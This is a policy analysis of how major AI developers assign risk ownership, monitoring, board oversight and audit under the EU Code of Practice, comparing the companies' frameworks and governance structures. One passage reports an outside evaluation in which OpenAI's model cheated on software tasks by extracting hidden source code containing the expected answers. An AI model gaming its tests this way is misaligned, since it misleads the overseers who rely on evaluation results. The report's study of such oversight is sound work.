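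Another technical question is whether Kaplan belongs to the management body. Palazzolo's profile of Anthropic's leadership for The Information, updated in May 2026, names seven directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but not Kaplan. If only directors counted, Kaplan could not be the Code's monitoring executive. But that reading would also exclude most heads of research and chief risk officers at American companies, and the Code uses those titles as examples. It makes more sense to include the senior officers who run the company from day to day.

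Without the presumption, Anthropic could argue that other safeguards do the same job. Its best candidate is the internal comment process, because the board receives the comments along with the decision. Since July 2026 Anthropic has promised the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, about one in fifteen of the roughly 3,000 that Palazzolo counted. Previously all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full report, and they now receive a version with minimal redactions. Many employees can still object, though none is assigned to do so.

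A head of responsible scaling and an Executive Risk Council might also help check release decisions, but Anthropic's current policy doesn't give either of them a part in this. Anthropic was recruiting the head in October 2024, and around the same time it published non-binding plans for the council to oversee its security programmes.

Anthropic met the ownership duty on paper in July 2025 and still does. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* already included a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decisions on risk with the chief executive. Anthropic only partly meets the support and monitoring duty on paper, as in July 2025, because the officer does most of the checking but also helps make those decisions and appears to run research.

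### OpenAI's leadership and Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence on every model the framework covers. The group assesses whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

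The chief executive also appoints the group's members and its chair. That limits the group's independence, but it isn't unusual for a management committee, and the Code allows its monitoring executive to report to the chief executive too.

The harder problem is that the framework lets OpenAI's leadership make decisions without the group's participation. This exception is evidently meant to keep the group from blocking a decision by not finishing its review. It could be read narrowly, as letting leadership go ahead when the group has seen the evidence but hasn't yet given its view, or broadly, as letting leadership leave the group out altogether. The exception can't be only for emergencies, because the framework has a separate fast-track procedure for urgent risks.

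Overruling the group would not conflict with Commitment 8, because monitoring doesn't include a veto. Bypassing the group is more serious, because a check is not dependable if the decision-maker can suspend it. A chief executive is most tempted to skip a review when it is likely to be unfavourable, which is also when the company most needs one. OpenAI could meet the Code's purpose by requiring the group to review any decision made without it soon afterwards.

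It is also unclear whether the group satisfies the Code's separation test. Its members come from across the company, which suggests a range of views, but they could include people who run research or products. To gain the presumption, OpenAI would have to identify at least one senior executive who is responsible for monitoring and does not run research or products.

OpenAI has met the ownership duty on paper. It has partly met the support and monitoring duty. The group has the right task, but leadership can bypass it, and its members may not be separate from the business they check. These findings apply at both dates, because the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 still relies on the older document for these details. The Code defines a management body by reference to national law, so OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has its own management body, but the executives who approve releases work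 for the American parent.

How Anthropic and OpenAI compare depends on whether the question is who can stop a release or whether advisers are separate from the decision. Anthropic scored 75% for an executive risk officer and OpenAI scored 0%. Anthropic's officer can probably stop a release, which OpenAI's advisers can't do. But the officer also makes the decision that he or she advises on, while OpenAI's advisers only advise.

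### Councils and executives at the other developers

The other large developers give these responsibilities to councils, senior executives or groups they describe only loosely. The table sets out what their own frameworks provide:

| Developer and text | Who approves | Who assesses or reviews | Ownership | Support and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) | One or more internal councils | A safety council that periodically reviews how the framework is working | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
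| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Staff who document the tests and recommend a decision | Met on paper | Partly met on paper |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Senior leadership | An evaluation team that reports serious results to three senior functions | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
| Meta, version 1.1 (July 2025) | A leadership team | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Partly met on paper | Not shown |
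| xAI (August 2025) | No named approver | Planned risk owners for particular dangers | Partly met on paper | Not shown |
| Mistral AI | No published framework | No published framework | Not shown | Not shown |

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework names three councils that may review and approve the response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It doesn't specify which of them has the final say. The AGI Safety Council also reviews how the company carries out the framework, so the same body may approve a plan and later check whether the process that produced it works. The framework doesn't list the councils' members, so an outsider can't tell whether research leaders sit on them.

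The evidence for these arrangements is firm only for July 2025, because the Future of Life Institute's table doesn't show whether version 3.0 kept them. For late 2026, each duty therefore counts as partly met at best.

Microsoft reverses the Code's arrangement. Its staff test a model before and after adding safeguards, then send the results and a case for deployment to the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme. Those executives, or their delegates, make the final decision. They must also consider whether those who prepared the case made a good-faith attempt to find the model's real capabilities.

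Microsoft's governance executives therefore hold the responsibility that the Code's arrangement gives to the head of research or product. If these executives don't run research or products, as the description suggests, Microsoft loses the Code's presumption for ownership. Microsoft's arrangement may still be a stronger safeguard, because the person who can refuse a release has less to gain from it. Its weakness is that the text doesn't clearly assign anyone to monitor the governance executives. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft only 25% for an executive risk officer, compared with 75% for risk owners.

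Amazon's framework sets thresholds for dangerous capability and clearly specifies who receives a report when a model exceeds one. The evaluation team notifies the senior vice president for the team that develops the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then reviews the planned safeguards and takes part in the go or no-go decision. The chief security officer would be a natural monitoring executive, since security is separate from model development. But the framework only ensures that this officer gets a report, and only after a model has exceeded a threshold. "Senior leadership" is also too vague to identify an owner.

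Meta relies more on the teams that build its models. Research and product teams review the risk that remains after safeguards, and reviewers from other disciplines join them as needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Because Meta decides when it needs the other reviewers, its framework doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the research and product teams looks at the evidence.

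In August 2025 xAI said it intended to appoint risk owners for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. These owners may not fit the Code's arrangement, because a person responsible for cyber risk across the company may have no authority over the product team whose model creates that risk. xAI's February 2025 draft applied only to future models not yet in development, so neither duty was shown in July 2025.

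The verdicts for Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI are the same for July 2025 and late 2026. The later verdicts for Microsoft and Amazon are less certain because both companies may since have written separate frameworks for SB 53. Mistral AI's verdict is unchanged because the company still had no published framework in November 2025.

### The case for a single decision-maker

A good argument for letting one person decide is that everyone knows who was responsible if a release goes wrong. When several people must approve, each may assume that another has looked closely, which is the dilution Schuett warned about. One person can also act faster than a committee, and OpenAI's rule that leadership can proceed without its advisers addresses a real risk of delay.

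In an emergency, someone needs the authority to shut off access to the model immediately. Under the Code, a company must send a first report to the authorities within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights.

The argument is much weaker for releases. Signatories have to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and an executive who follows the assessment as it happens need not delay the release much. A company could also let one person stop a model but require two to release it.

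The Code doesn't prevent a company from having a single decision-maker. A chief executive can make every release decision as long as another executive, who doesn't run research or products, is responsible for the risk assessments. The board can then compare the assessment with the decision. Anthropic's arrangement is less clear because two decision-makers share responsibility, and one of them is also the main checker.

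Relying on one person is also risky because that person could misuse a powerful model. The Code's definition of insider threats lists senior management as an example. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic expects that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers will need controls that stop even their chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

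Separating oversight from decision-making makes the oversight less expert. Kaplan co-wrote influential research on how language models improve with size, data and computing power, and few professional risk managers could question a technical evaluation as well as he could. An executive who gives up research to monitor risk will also gradually lose touch with the research. These are good reasons to keep people like Kaplan involved in the decision, but someone else can be the main check on it. Anthropic could leave its officer's approval powers as they are and make another executive responsible for the risk assessments. OpenAI could let its chief executive keep the final say, but allow decisions without the Safety Advisory Group only in emergencies and have the group review them afterwards.

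## Checking for board oversight

At most AI developers, the executives who approve a model and those who check it report to the same chief executive. Risk oversight means supervising all of them, including the chief executive. The Code assigns this role to people outside the executive team, so a company can do well on risk ownership and monitoring and still have nobody responsible for oversight.

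### What earns the presumption

A large developer is presumed to fulfil the oversight requirement only if it has either a specific board committee or "one or multiple suitable independent bodies", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute.

A company whose whole board supervises model risk can still satisfy the general duty in Measure 8.1, which refers to the supervisory side of the management body without mentioning committees. But it loses the presumption of compliance, because a full board doesn't count as a committee. The preference for a committee makes practical sense. A full board has to supervise the whole business in a handful of meetings a year, and each director can assume that another has read the safety papers closely.

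The Code doesn't define "suitable". Since it requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, a suitable body is presumably one that can really supervise that work. Four questions help to test this:

- Does the body's mandate name risk from AI models, or only risk in general?
- Who appoints and removes its members?
- Which reports reach it, and do they arrive before a release or after it?
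- Can it stop a release, or does the company only inform it of one?

A company can fail the last test and still comply, because Commitment 8 gives nobody a veto. But a body that learns about releases only afterwards needs some other way to influence executives, such as the power to replace them. The answers are often in corporate charters, stock market filings or agreements with regulators rather than in the safety framework.

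### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In July 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave oversight to the Safety and Security Committee of the company's board. The committee could examine OpenAI's processes, review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. Under the framework's wording, the power to reverse a decision belonged to the board. Stelling and colleagues gave this arrangement 90% for board-level oversight, the joint highest score among the 12 companies.

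Three months later OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit that had founded OpenAI kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and attached conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the committee's powers in much more detail than OpenAI's frameworks do.

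The committee now belongs to the nonprofit, while the corporation builds and sells the models. The committee's mandate dates from a board resolution of September 2024 and covers safety and security processes "with respect to model development and deployment". The memorandum requires a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the corporation's own risk thresholds.

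The memorandum shows that the committee can halt a release itself, whereas the Preparedness Framework implies that the committee reviews decisions and the board reverses them. The memorandum also describes the power to halt a release as one the committee already had, so the framework of July 2025 probably understated the committee's power.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees, and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about AI safety and security. This is a strong right to information, but it covers only what management has chosen to tell the directors. If executives kept a worrying test result from the board, the committee would have to use its separate power to demand reports to learn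 of it, and would need some reason to ask.

The committee's independence is less secure. The nonprofit's board appoints and removes the corporation's directors, and most of the same people may sit on both boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the corporation's board within a year of the recapitalization. The committee had four members after the restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the attorney Tyler Whitmer. Only the chair has to be one of the excluded directors, so the conditions allow the other three members to sit on the board of the company they supervise.

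OpenAI has since added a committee member in the same position as Kolter. According to the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, Paul Christiano has joined its board and the committee, and will attend the corporation's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The agreements also try to address the conflict facing directors who sit on both boards. When the corporation's directors decide a safety or security matter, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' returns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has scrutinised the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the agreements and regards this rule as the most important. Fortune (2025) likewise describes the priority of safety over financial considerations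 as central to the commitments. The rule is legally binding, but it would be difficult to prove that a director considered profits when voting.

OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control. These notice requirements don't give the attorney general a right to refuse a change, but the attorney general could take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco.

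The committee is hard to classify under the Code, but it fits better as a suitable independent body than as a committee of the management body. It belongs to the nonprofit, so it isn't strictly part of the body that runs the corporation. Its mandate explicitly includes model development, its chair sees the board's papers, and it can stop a release without the consent of the executives it supervises.

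The Frontier Governance Framework assigns oversight for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who would struggle to qualify for the presumption on their own. They are a full board, not a committee, and a parent company normally appoints its subsidiary's directors. As directors of the legal provider in the EU, they could in principle refuse to place a model on the European market. But the framework doesn't describe such a power, and the only documents it commits OpenAI to sending them are material updates to the framework itself. OpenAI also sends those updates to the Safety and Security Committee, so the stronger body remains involved.

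OpenAI formally met the oversight duty in July 2025, and still does, because it has the committee. If the unredacted framework sent to the AI Office relies only on the Irish directors, the Office would have good reason to ask what those directors can do when the American parent wants to release a model.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic divides oversight between its directors and an outside trust. Neither is a dedicated risk committee, so Stelling and colleagues gave the company only 25% for board-level oversight. They gave it 75% on a separate criterion for oversight bodies outside the board, where Google DeepMind got 10% and every other company got 0%.

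Anthropic, like the corporation that OpenAI formed in 2025, is a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form lets directors pursue the public interest alongside stockholders' financial interests. It doesn't ensure that they will, since stockholders who care mainly about returns can elect directors who agree with them. Anthropic therefore created Class T stock, which only its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds and which lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors.

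Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. This protects them from executives and investors, but it also means nobody outside the trust routinely holds them to account.

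The trust has substantial power over the board, but that power is easy to overstate. The board had seven seats in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust controlled the other four seats. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of them, and the fourth was vacant.

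The vacancy mattered because Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the board supervises, can break a tie. With six directors, the trust's three appointees could at most have tied a vote if the other three opposed them, and Amodei would have decided the result. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

Anthropic's planned stock market listing will further strengthen the founders' position. Anthropic told investors in its October filing that the founders' holding company will receive 50.1% of general votes, including in elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust would still elect a majority of the board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also chairs the board that supervises her and the other executives.

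People have long disputed whether anyone can overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders apparently could, and that Anthropic hadn't published enough for anyone to judge how. In the corporate charter in force before the listing, loops found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. The listing may change who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as allowing the founders to do so if employees join them.

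On that interpretation, the founders can't remove the trust's influence by themselves, which is some protection. But the trust would be weakest in one of the situations where an outside body is most useful, when the founders and staff agree, for example in wanting to release a model that outsiders think is too dangerous.

The trust's position is closer to that of a controlling shareholder than a risk committee. Electing and removing directors can change a company's direction over months, but it is a poor way to stop a release planned for next week. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its appointment of Narasimhan supports this description, which need not be a criticism. He runs the drug company Novartis and, according to Anthropic, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That is relevant experience of bringing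 risky products to market under regulation, though it isn't expertise in testing AI models.

Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust a more direct role. Under the version in force in July 2025, Anthropic consulted the trust on changes to the policy and sent it deployment decisions, with the supporting safety reports, before deploying. The board also received these reports and approved the policy. Under the 2026 version, the board and the trust normally receive the broader Risk Reports after the executives have decided, and not necessarily before a particular release. The trust can now request an external review, which makes it less dependent on the company's own account.

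Anthropic met the oversight duty on paper at both dates, because its board receives the risk assessments and the executives' decisions, and most board members hold no executive post. It is doubtful that Anthropic qualifies for the presumption, because it would have to argue that the trust is a suitable independent body, and the AI Office would need to see the unpublished trust agreement to judge how independent the trust is. It would be simpler for the board to create a small risk committee made up mostly of directors elected by the trust.

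### What the board scores count

Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for board-level oversight. Anthropic was third with 25%. The other nine companies scored 10% or less, including G42, despite its Frontier AI Governance Board.

Naver's score shows why the criterion is an imperfect guide to the Code. Its framework lets the board, or a risk management committee, make the final decision about a risky model. That puts the board above management, but it also makes the directors responsible for the decision, which under the Code is closer to ownership than to oversight. If the board approves a release, it can't independently oversee its own decision. OpenAI's committee has a clearer oversight role because executives decide first and the committee can step in.

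The low scores of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are hard to interpret because large public companies describe their boards in documents other than their frameworks.

### Does a general audit committee count?

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all trade on Nasdaq, whose rules require an audit committee of at least three independent directors. That committee is in roughly the right position to oversee risk, but none of the four companies' frameworks clearly links it to the company's models.

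At Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the committee belongs to the board of the company that develops the models. Google DeepMind is harder to assess because it is a laboratory inside Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Google signed the Code, but the audit committee belongs to Alphabet's board, so on a literal reading it isn't a committee of the signatory's own management body.

Belonging to the parent company shouldn't disqualify Alphabet's committee. Alphabet's outside directors have authority over Google and don't report to the laboratory's leaders, so their committee could be a suitable independent body. OpenAI's committee also belongs to an organisation above the company that makes the models, so accepting one and rejecting the other on that ground alone would be inconsistent.

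The mandate is the bigger obstacle. A company can reasonably argue that a general mandate is enough. The Code gives an audit committee as an example and doesn't require a committee devoted to AI. A charter that covers the company's major risks would, in ordinary language, include the risk that one of its models helps cause a disaster. Proportionality, one of the principles the European Commission uses to interpret Commitment 8, also counts against making a company set up a new committee when an existing one could do the work.

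But audit committees usually look at risks to the company, and systemic risk is a risk to the public. The two overlap when a disaster would lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers, but a disaster can also harm the public while costing the company little. Suppose a model gives useful help to someone planning a biological attack, and investigators never discover the model's role. The public harm could be enormous, while the developer would lose no money. A committee that considers only what could seriously damage the business might never discuss this possibility.

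The Code's wording also suggests that a general mandate is not enough. Signatories must "clearly define" responsibilities for systemic risk, but if a charter never mentions AI models, directors have to infer that the responsibility is theirs. If a general mandate were enough, nearly every listed company would satisfy this part of the presumption automatically, and the requirement would add nothing for the developers with the most resources. The principle of *effet utile*, which favours interpretations that give a provision practical effect, counts against that reading.

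A general risk mandate therefore shouldn't be enough for the presumption to apply. It can apply to an audit committee if the company assigns the task to the committee in writing and the committee receives regular reports on model risk. One sentence in the framework is enough for the written assignment. This would take Alphabet or Amazon very little effort, and the staff who run safety tests would know which directors are supposed to see the results.

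In 2024, Alphabet shareholders voted on a proposal to add AI to the charter of the board's Audit and Compliance Committee, and Amazon shareholders voted on one to create a separate board committee for AI. Both proposals failed. This left the committees' role in overseeing AI less explicit than the proposers wanted, though it doesn't show that the boards ignored AI.

Google DeepMind's framework has become less informative. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 replaced the names of its three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The councils may well still exist, but they were already a weak basis for oversight because the framework did not show that they were independent of the executives whose decisions they reviewed.

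The resulting verdicts on oversight are:

| Developer | Body with the best claim to oversight | Main gap | July 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Its members may also sit on the corporation's board | Met on paper | Met on paper |
| Anthropic | Board of directors, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No dedicated risk committee in its policy | Met on paper | Met on paper |
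| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's audit committee | The framework doesn't link it to model risk | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
| Microsoft | Audit committee | The framework doesn't link it to model risk | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
| Amazon | Audit committee | The framework doesn't link it to model risk | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
| Meta | Audit committee | The framework doesn't link it to model risk | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
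| xAI | None identified | The framework assigns no board oversight | Not shown | Not shown |
| Mistral AI | None identified | No published framework | Not shown | Not shown |

The four verdicts of "partly met on paper" depend on the companies' general arrangements for supervising risk. They would be "not shown" if judged on the companies' safety frameworks alone. A verdict could rise if the company's board has formally made a committee responsible for model risk, which it can do by resolution without rewriting the framework.

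xAI is now part of SpaceX, which makes it another laboratory inside a larger company. SpaceX's directors could oversee its models in the same way that Alphabet's could oversee Google DeepMind's, but a general mandate would be even less convincing there. A board whose main business is rockets and satellites has plenty of serious risks to discuss before it reaches the misuse of a chatbot. Elon Musk also leads both businesses, so directors would need real independence from Musk for their supervision to mean much.

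If Mistral AI is small enough for the Code's lighter rules, it would need only one director for board oversight. The company would still have to choose that director, and it has published nothing showing that it has done so.

### The case for bodies outside the board

The Code's second route reflects a doubt about boards, whose directors owe their duties to the company, often own its stock, and may lose their seats if they displease its main investors. Even a conscientious director can find it hard to stop a profitable release to protect people who aren't customers or stockholders. An outside body can have a different purpose, and the company can pay the body's members without giving them a financial stake in the next model.

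A company can also legally bind itself, by contract, to follow a separate organisation's decisions, whereas a board can often abolish an internal advisory council as easily as it created one. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, works roughly this way. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company engages the board's members. The Oversight Board's mandate doesn't cover the dangers of Meta's AI models, so it can't fill the gap in Meta's framework. But it shows that a large technology company can accept outside decisions on a sensitive subject.

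In principle, one body could serve several developers. It would see more safety assessments than any single company's directors and could notice when one developer's evidence was unusually thin. But competitors would have to trust it with their secrets, and it might come to depend on fees from the companies it judged.

Such bodies have a mixed record, and the failures had different causes. Google's external council on AI ethics lacked legitimacy from the start, and Google closed it in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over two of its members. The ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, had three years to establish itself but no way to make the company consult it. In 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without asking the board first, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned.

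Axon's case illustrates the usual objection to outside bodies, that they have too little information and too little power. Each problem makes the other worse, because a body that learns of a decision late can't use its powers in time, and executives have little reason to brief a body they can safely ignore. Moving the body inside the company gives it better access to staff and test results, but makes it easier for executives to choose its members and influence its work.

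The objection is a good reason to design these bodies carefully, and OpenAI's agreement with California shows how a company can answer much of it. The committee's chair attends the corporation's board meetings, and the contract gives the committee a right of approval. The nonprofit can also use the corporation's staff, research and models without charge where it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two organisations about what it needs. These terms give the committee a better chance of examining a model for itself than an advisory council has when it depends on slides from management.

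Formal power also doesn't guarantee that a board's decision will stand. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, but reversed the decision within days under pressure from staff and investors. Halting one release is a smaller step, and a committee may find it easier to defend, particularly if it can point to a test result. A trust whose main sanction is to replace directors may hesitate to use it over a single model, even if it has serious doubts. This is a reason to give overseers powers they can use in ordinary circumstances.

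An outside body also can't study every product update, since large developers release new models several times a year. It needs a rule that important cases are automatically reported to it, such as a required report before the release of any model that has crossed a new threshold of dangerous capability. Anthropic could add such a rule without giving its trust a veto over every model. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could adopt the same rule for their audit committees.

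## Checking for internal audit and outside assurance

A board committee can halt a dangerous release only if it knows that something is wrong. The executive who monitors risk can warn the directors, but also helps run the risk process and so would partly be assessing their own work. Assurance comes from someone outside the process, who collects evidence on whether it works and reports to the board.

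Suppose a company promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The monitoring executive looks at the next model's results, while an assurance provider checks whether staff ran the tests for every release in the past year and whether the tests could have detected that ability.

### What "if available" and "as appropriate" leave open

Measure 8.1 in the European Commission's text requires "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance". "As appropriate" applies only to external assurance, so every signatory needs some internal assurance. The words "if available" mean that a company doesn't have to create an audit department, but it must still give responsibility for assurance to someone who can report to the board.

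The Code gives little guidance on who could provide this assurance. Its presumption of fulfilment allows even "a relevant sub-committee" to be responsible. A subcommittee would be a poor choice if the same directors also oversaw the risk process, because they would be providing assurance to themselves.

How much external assurance is "appropriate" depends partly on how strong the internal assurance is. A developer with a well-staffed audit department could argue that it needs little outside help, which would be much harder for a developer whose only reviewers come from its own safety team. The Code doesn't specify how often audits should happen or how much the auditors should see.

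Measure 1.3 comes closer to describing an audit. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, a signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework, including any departures and the reasons for them. But the measure allows the risk team to assess itself. A large developer could meet much of the assurance duty at little cost by having an internal auditor do this assessment and present it to the board.

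### Testing a model and auditing a company

AI companies already invite outside scrutiny, but most of it concerns their models. For example, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a version without its usual guardrails. While measuring how well the model handled software tasks, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. For instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

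This finding is useful information about a model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's risk process works. An auditor of that process would ask whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the finding in time and what OpenAI's leadership did about it. The auditor would also need more freedom to report than METR had, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

The Code treats these activities separately too. Measure 7.4 requires signatories to give the AI Office any available reports from outside model evaluators and security reviewers. A company could submit many such reports and still have nobody who tells the board whether its risk process is adequate.

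The most detailed proposal for filling this gap comes from Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, who wrote it partly to inform guidance on Commitment 8. They found little evidence that outside assurance extended to companies' governance or to their compliance with their own safety frameworks. They divide possible audits into three levels:

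| Level | What the auditor checks | How quickly findings date | Cost and disruption | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether safety tests reflect the model's real behaviour and filters hold up under attack | Quickly | High | Theft of the model's weights |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in daily use | More slowly | Medium | How often attacks on the model succeed |
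| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information | Slowest | Low | Technical controls that fail despite sound procedures |

Governance audits fit Commitment 8 best, because the duty concerns the company's processes. They are also the cheapest, since auditors mostly interview people and read documents. But a company can pass such an audit and still be unsafe. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach, but had not patched known vulnerabilities.

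Anthropic has had a less serious problem of this kind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. These automated filters detect dangerous requests or answers, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. A system audit would have had a good chance of finding the gap, which a governance audit could easily have missed. The assurance duty covers "measures" as well as processes, so a large developer needs system audits too.

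### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Schuett proposed the three lines model for AI companies in 2022 and later argued specifically for internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, this was among the first arguments that internal auditors could cover organisational risks that model evaluations don't. Schuett also cautioned that auditors may lack the technical expertise, that audits may clash with rapid releases, and that it is hard to stay independent in a fast-moving, founder-run company.

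The lack of expertise is a bigger problem for some audits than others. Few auditors can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good, but checking access controls or approval records takes skills that auditors already have. A company can also hire different people for different tasks. Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements:

- An in-house team knows the company well and can work within its security systems, but outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework. If auditors come from the safety team, they may end up reviewing controls they helped design.
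- An outside firm can start quickly and brings established audit methods. It knows less about the technology, and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting to the company.
- In a co-sourced arrangement, an internal chief audit executive runs the programme and brings in specialists. This takes more coordination.

Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal chief audit executive who can call on outside specialists. A company can change how much of its audit work it outsources over time. Monzo, a British online bank, moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a co-sourced one and then to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024. A young AI company could do the same, so lacking an audit department is a weak reason for having no assurance.

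A more serious difficulty is that annual audits can be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between audits. Risks can change even faster. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were closely directing cyberattacks that used its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An auditor who set the year's priorities in August would have been relying on outdated information by November.

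More frequent audits would help, but they take up the time of the same staff who run safety tests and respond to incidents. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, and twice-yearly or quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. A rapid review of a new problem takes six to eight weeks and provides only limited assurance. Automated checks can run continuously on records such as access logs, but they are expensive to set up, and someone has to check that the software works correctly.

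Even a rapid review would take about half the usual interval between major releases, so auditors can't realistically examine every model before launch. They don't have to, because the monitoring executive assesses each model and the auditor reports on a process that should change much less often than the models.

Secrecy can limit what auditors see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence:

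- structural information, such as organisation charts and policies
- procedural information, such as system documentation and methods for evaluating models
- operational information, such as staff interviews and incident records
- technical information, such as system logs and model weights

Charts and policies are usually safe to share, but they only show how a company intends to work. Auditors need operational evidence to find out whether staff follow the rules. According to Gomez and colleagues, audits related to the 737 MAX found that Boeing had documented procedures that staff systematically failed to follow.

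Technical evidence is the most dangerous to share, since a thief could misuse a model's weights. Companies can limit this risk with secure rooms, supervised sessions and temporary access. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluation group Apollo Research access to the internal reasoning of two models for a fixed period, with a usage cap. Secrecy is also a good reason to have an in-house auditor, who already works within the company's security systems. An auditor who still can't see enough should offer only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

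### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in 2025, and seven of the companies scored 0% for involving internal audit. Of the other five, Microsoft scored 50%, and Anthropic and G42 scored 25% each. Stelling and colleagues argue that independent checks in other high-risk industries help prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety.

Microsoft states that its framework is subject to the company's wider governance procedures, including independent internal audit. This identifies a suitable party to provide assurance, which most competitors don't do. But the framework doesn't specify whether the auditors examine the risk process as a whole or how often they do so. As written, it therefore partly meets the assurance duty.

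On paper, Anthropic partly met the duty in July 2025. In version 2.2 of its policy, then in force, it promised an outside review roughly once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, along with more frequent internal reviews. The outside review would audit process, but it would check only compliance, not whether the procedures were good enough. The policy also didn't assign the internal reviews to an independent auditor.

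OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from the same period, provided for outside testing of models and safeguards when OpenAI thought a release warranted it. Because this was only a promise to test models, it did not show assurance in July 2025. Mistral AI and every company that scored 0% also did not show assurance.

Large listed companies may well do more than they describe, but having an internal audit department should earn less credit for assurance than having a general audit committee earns for oversight. A committee with a broad mandate is responsible for all major risks, whereas auditors provide assurance only on the subjects they audit. Google, Amazon and Meta should therefore each be marked "not shown" for assurance until the company publicly assigns its auditors to examine model risk.

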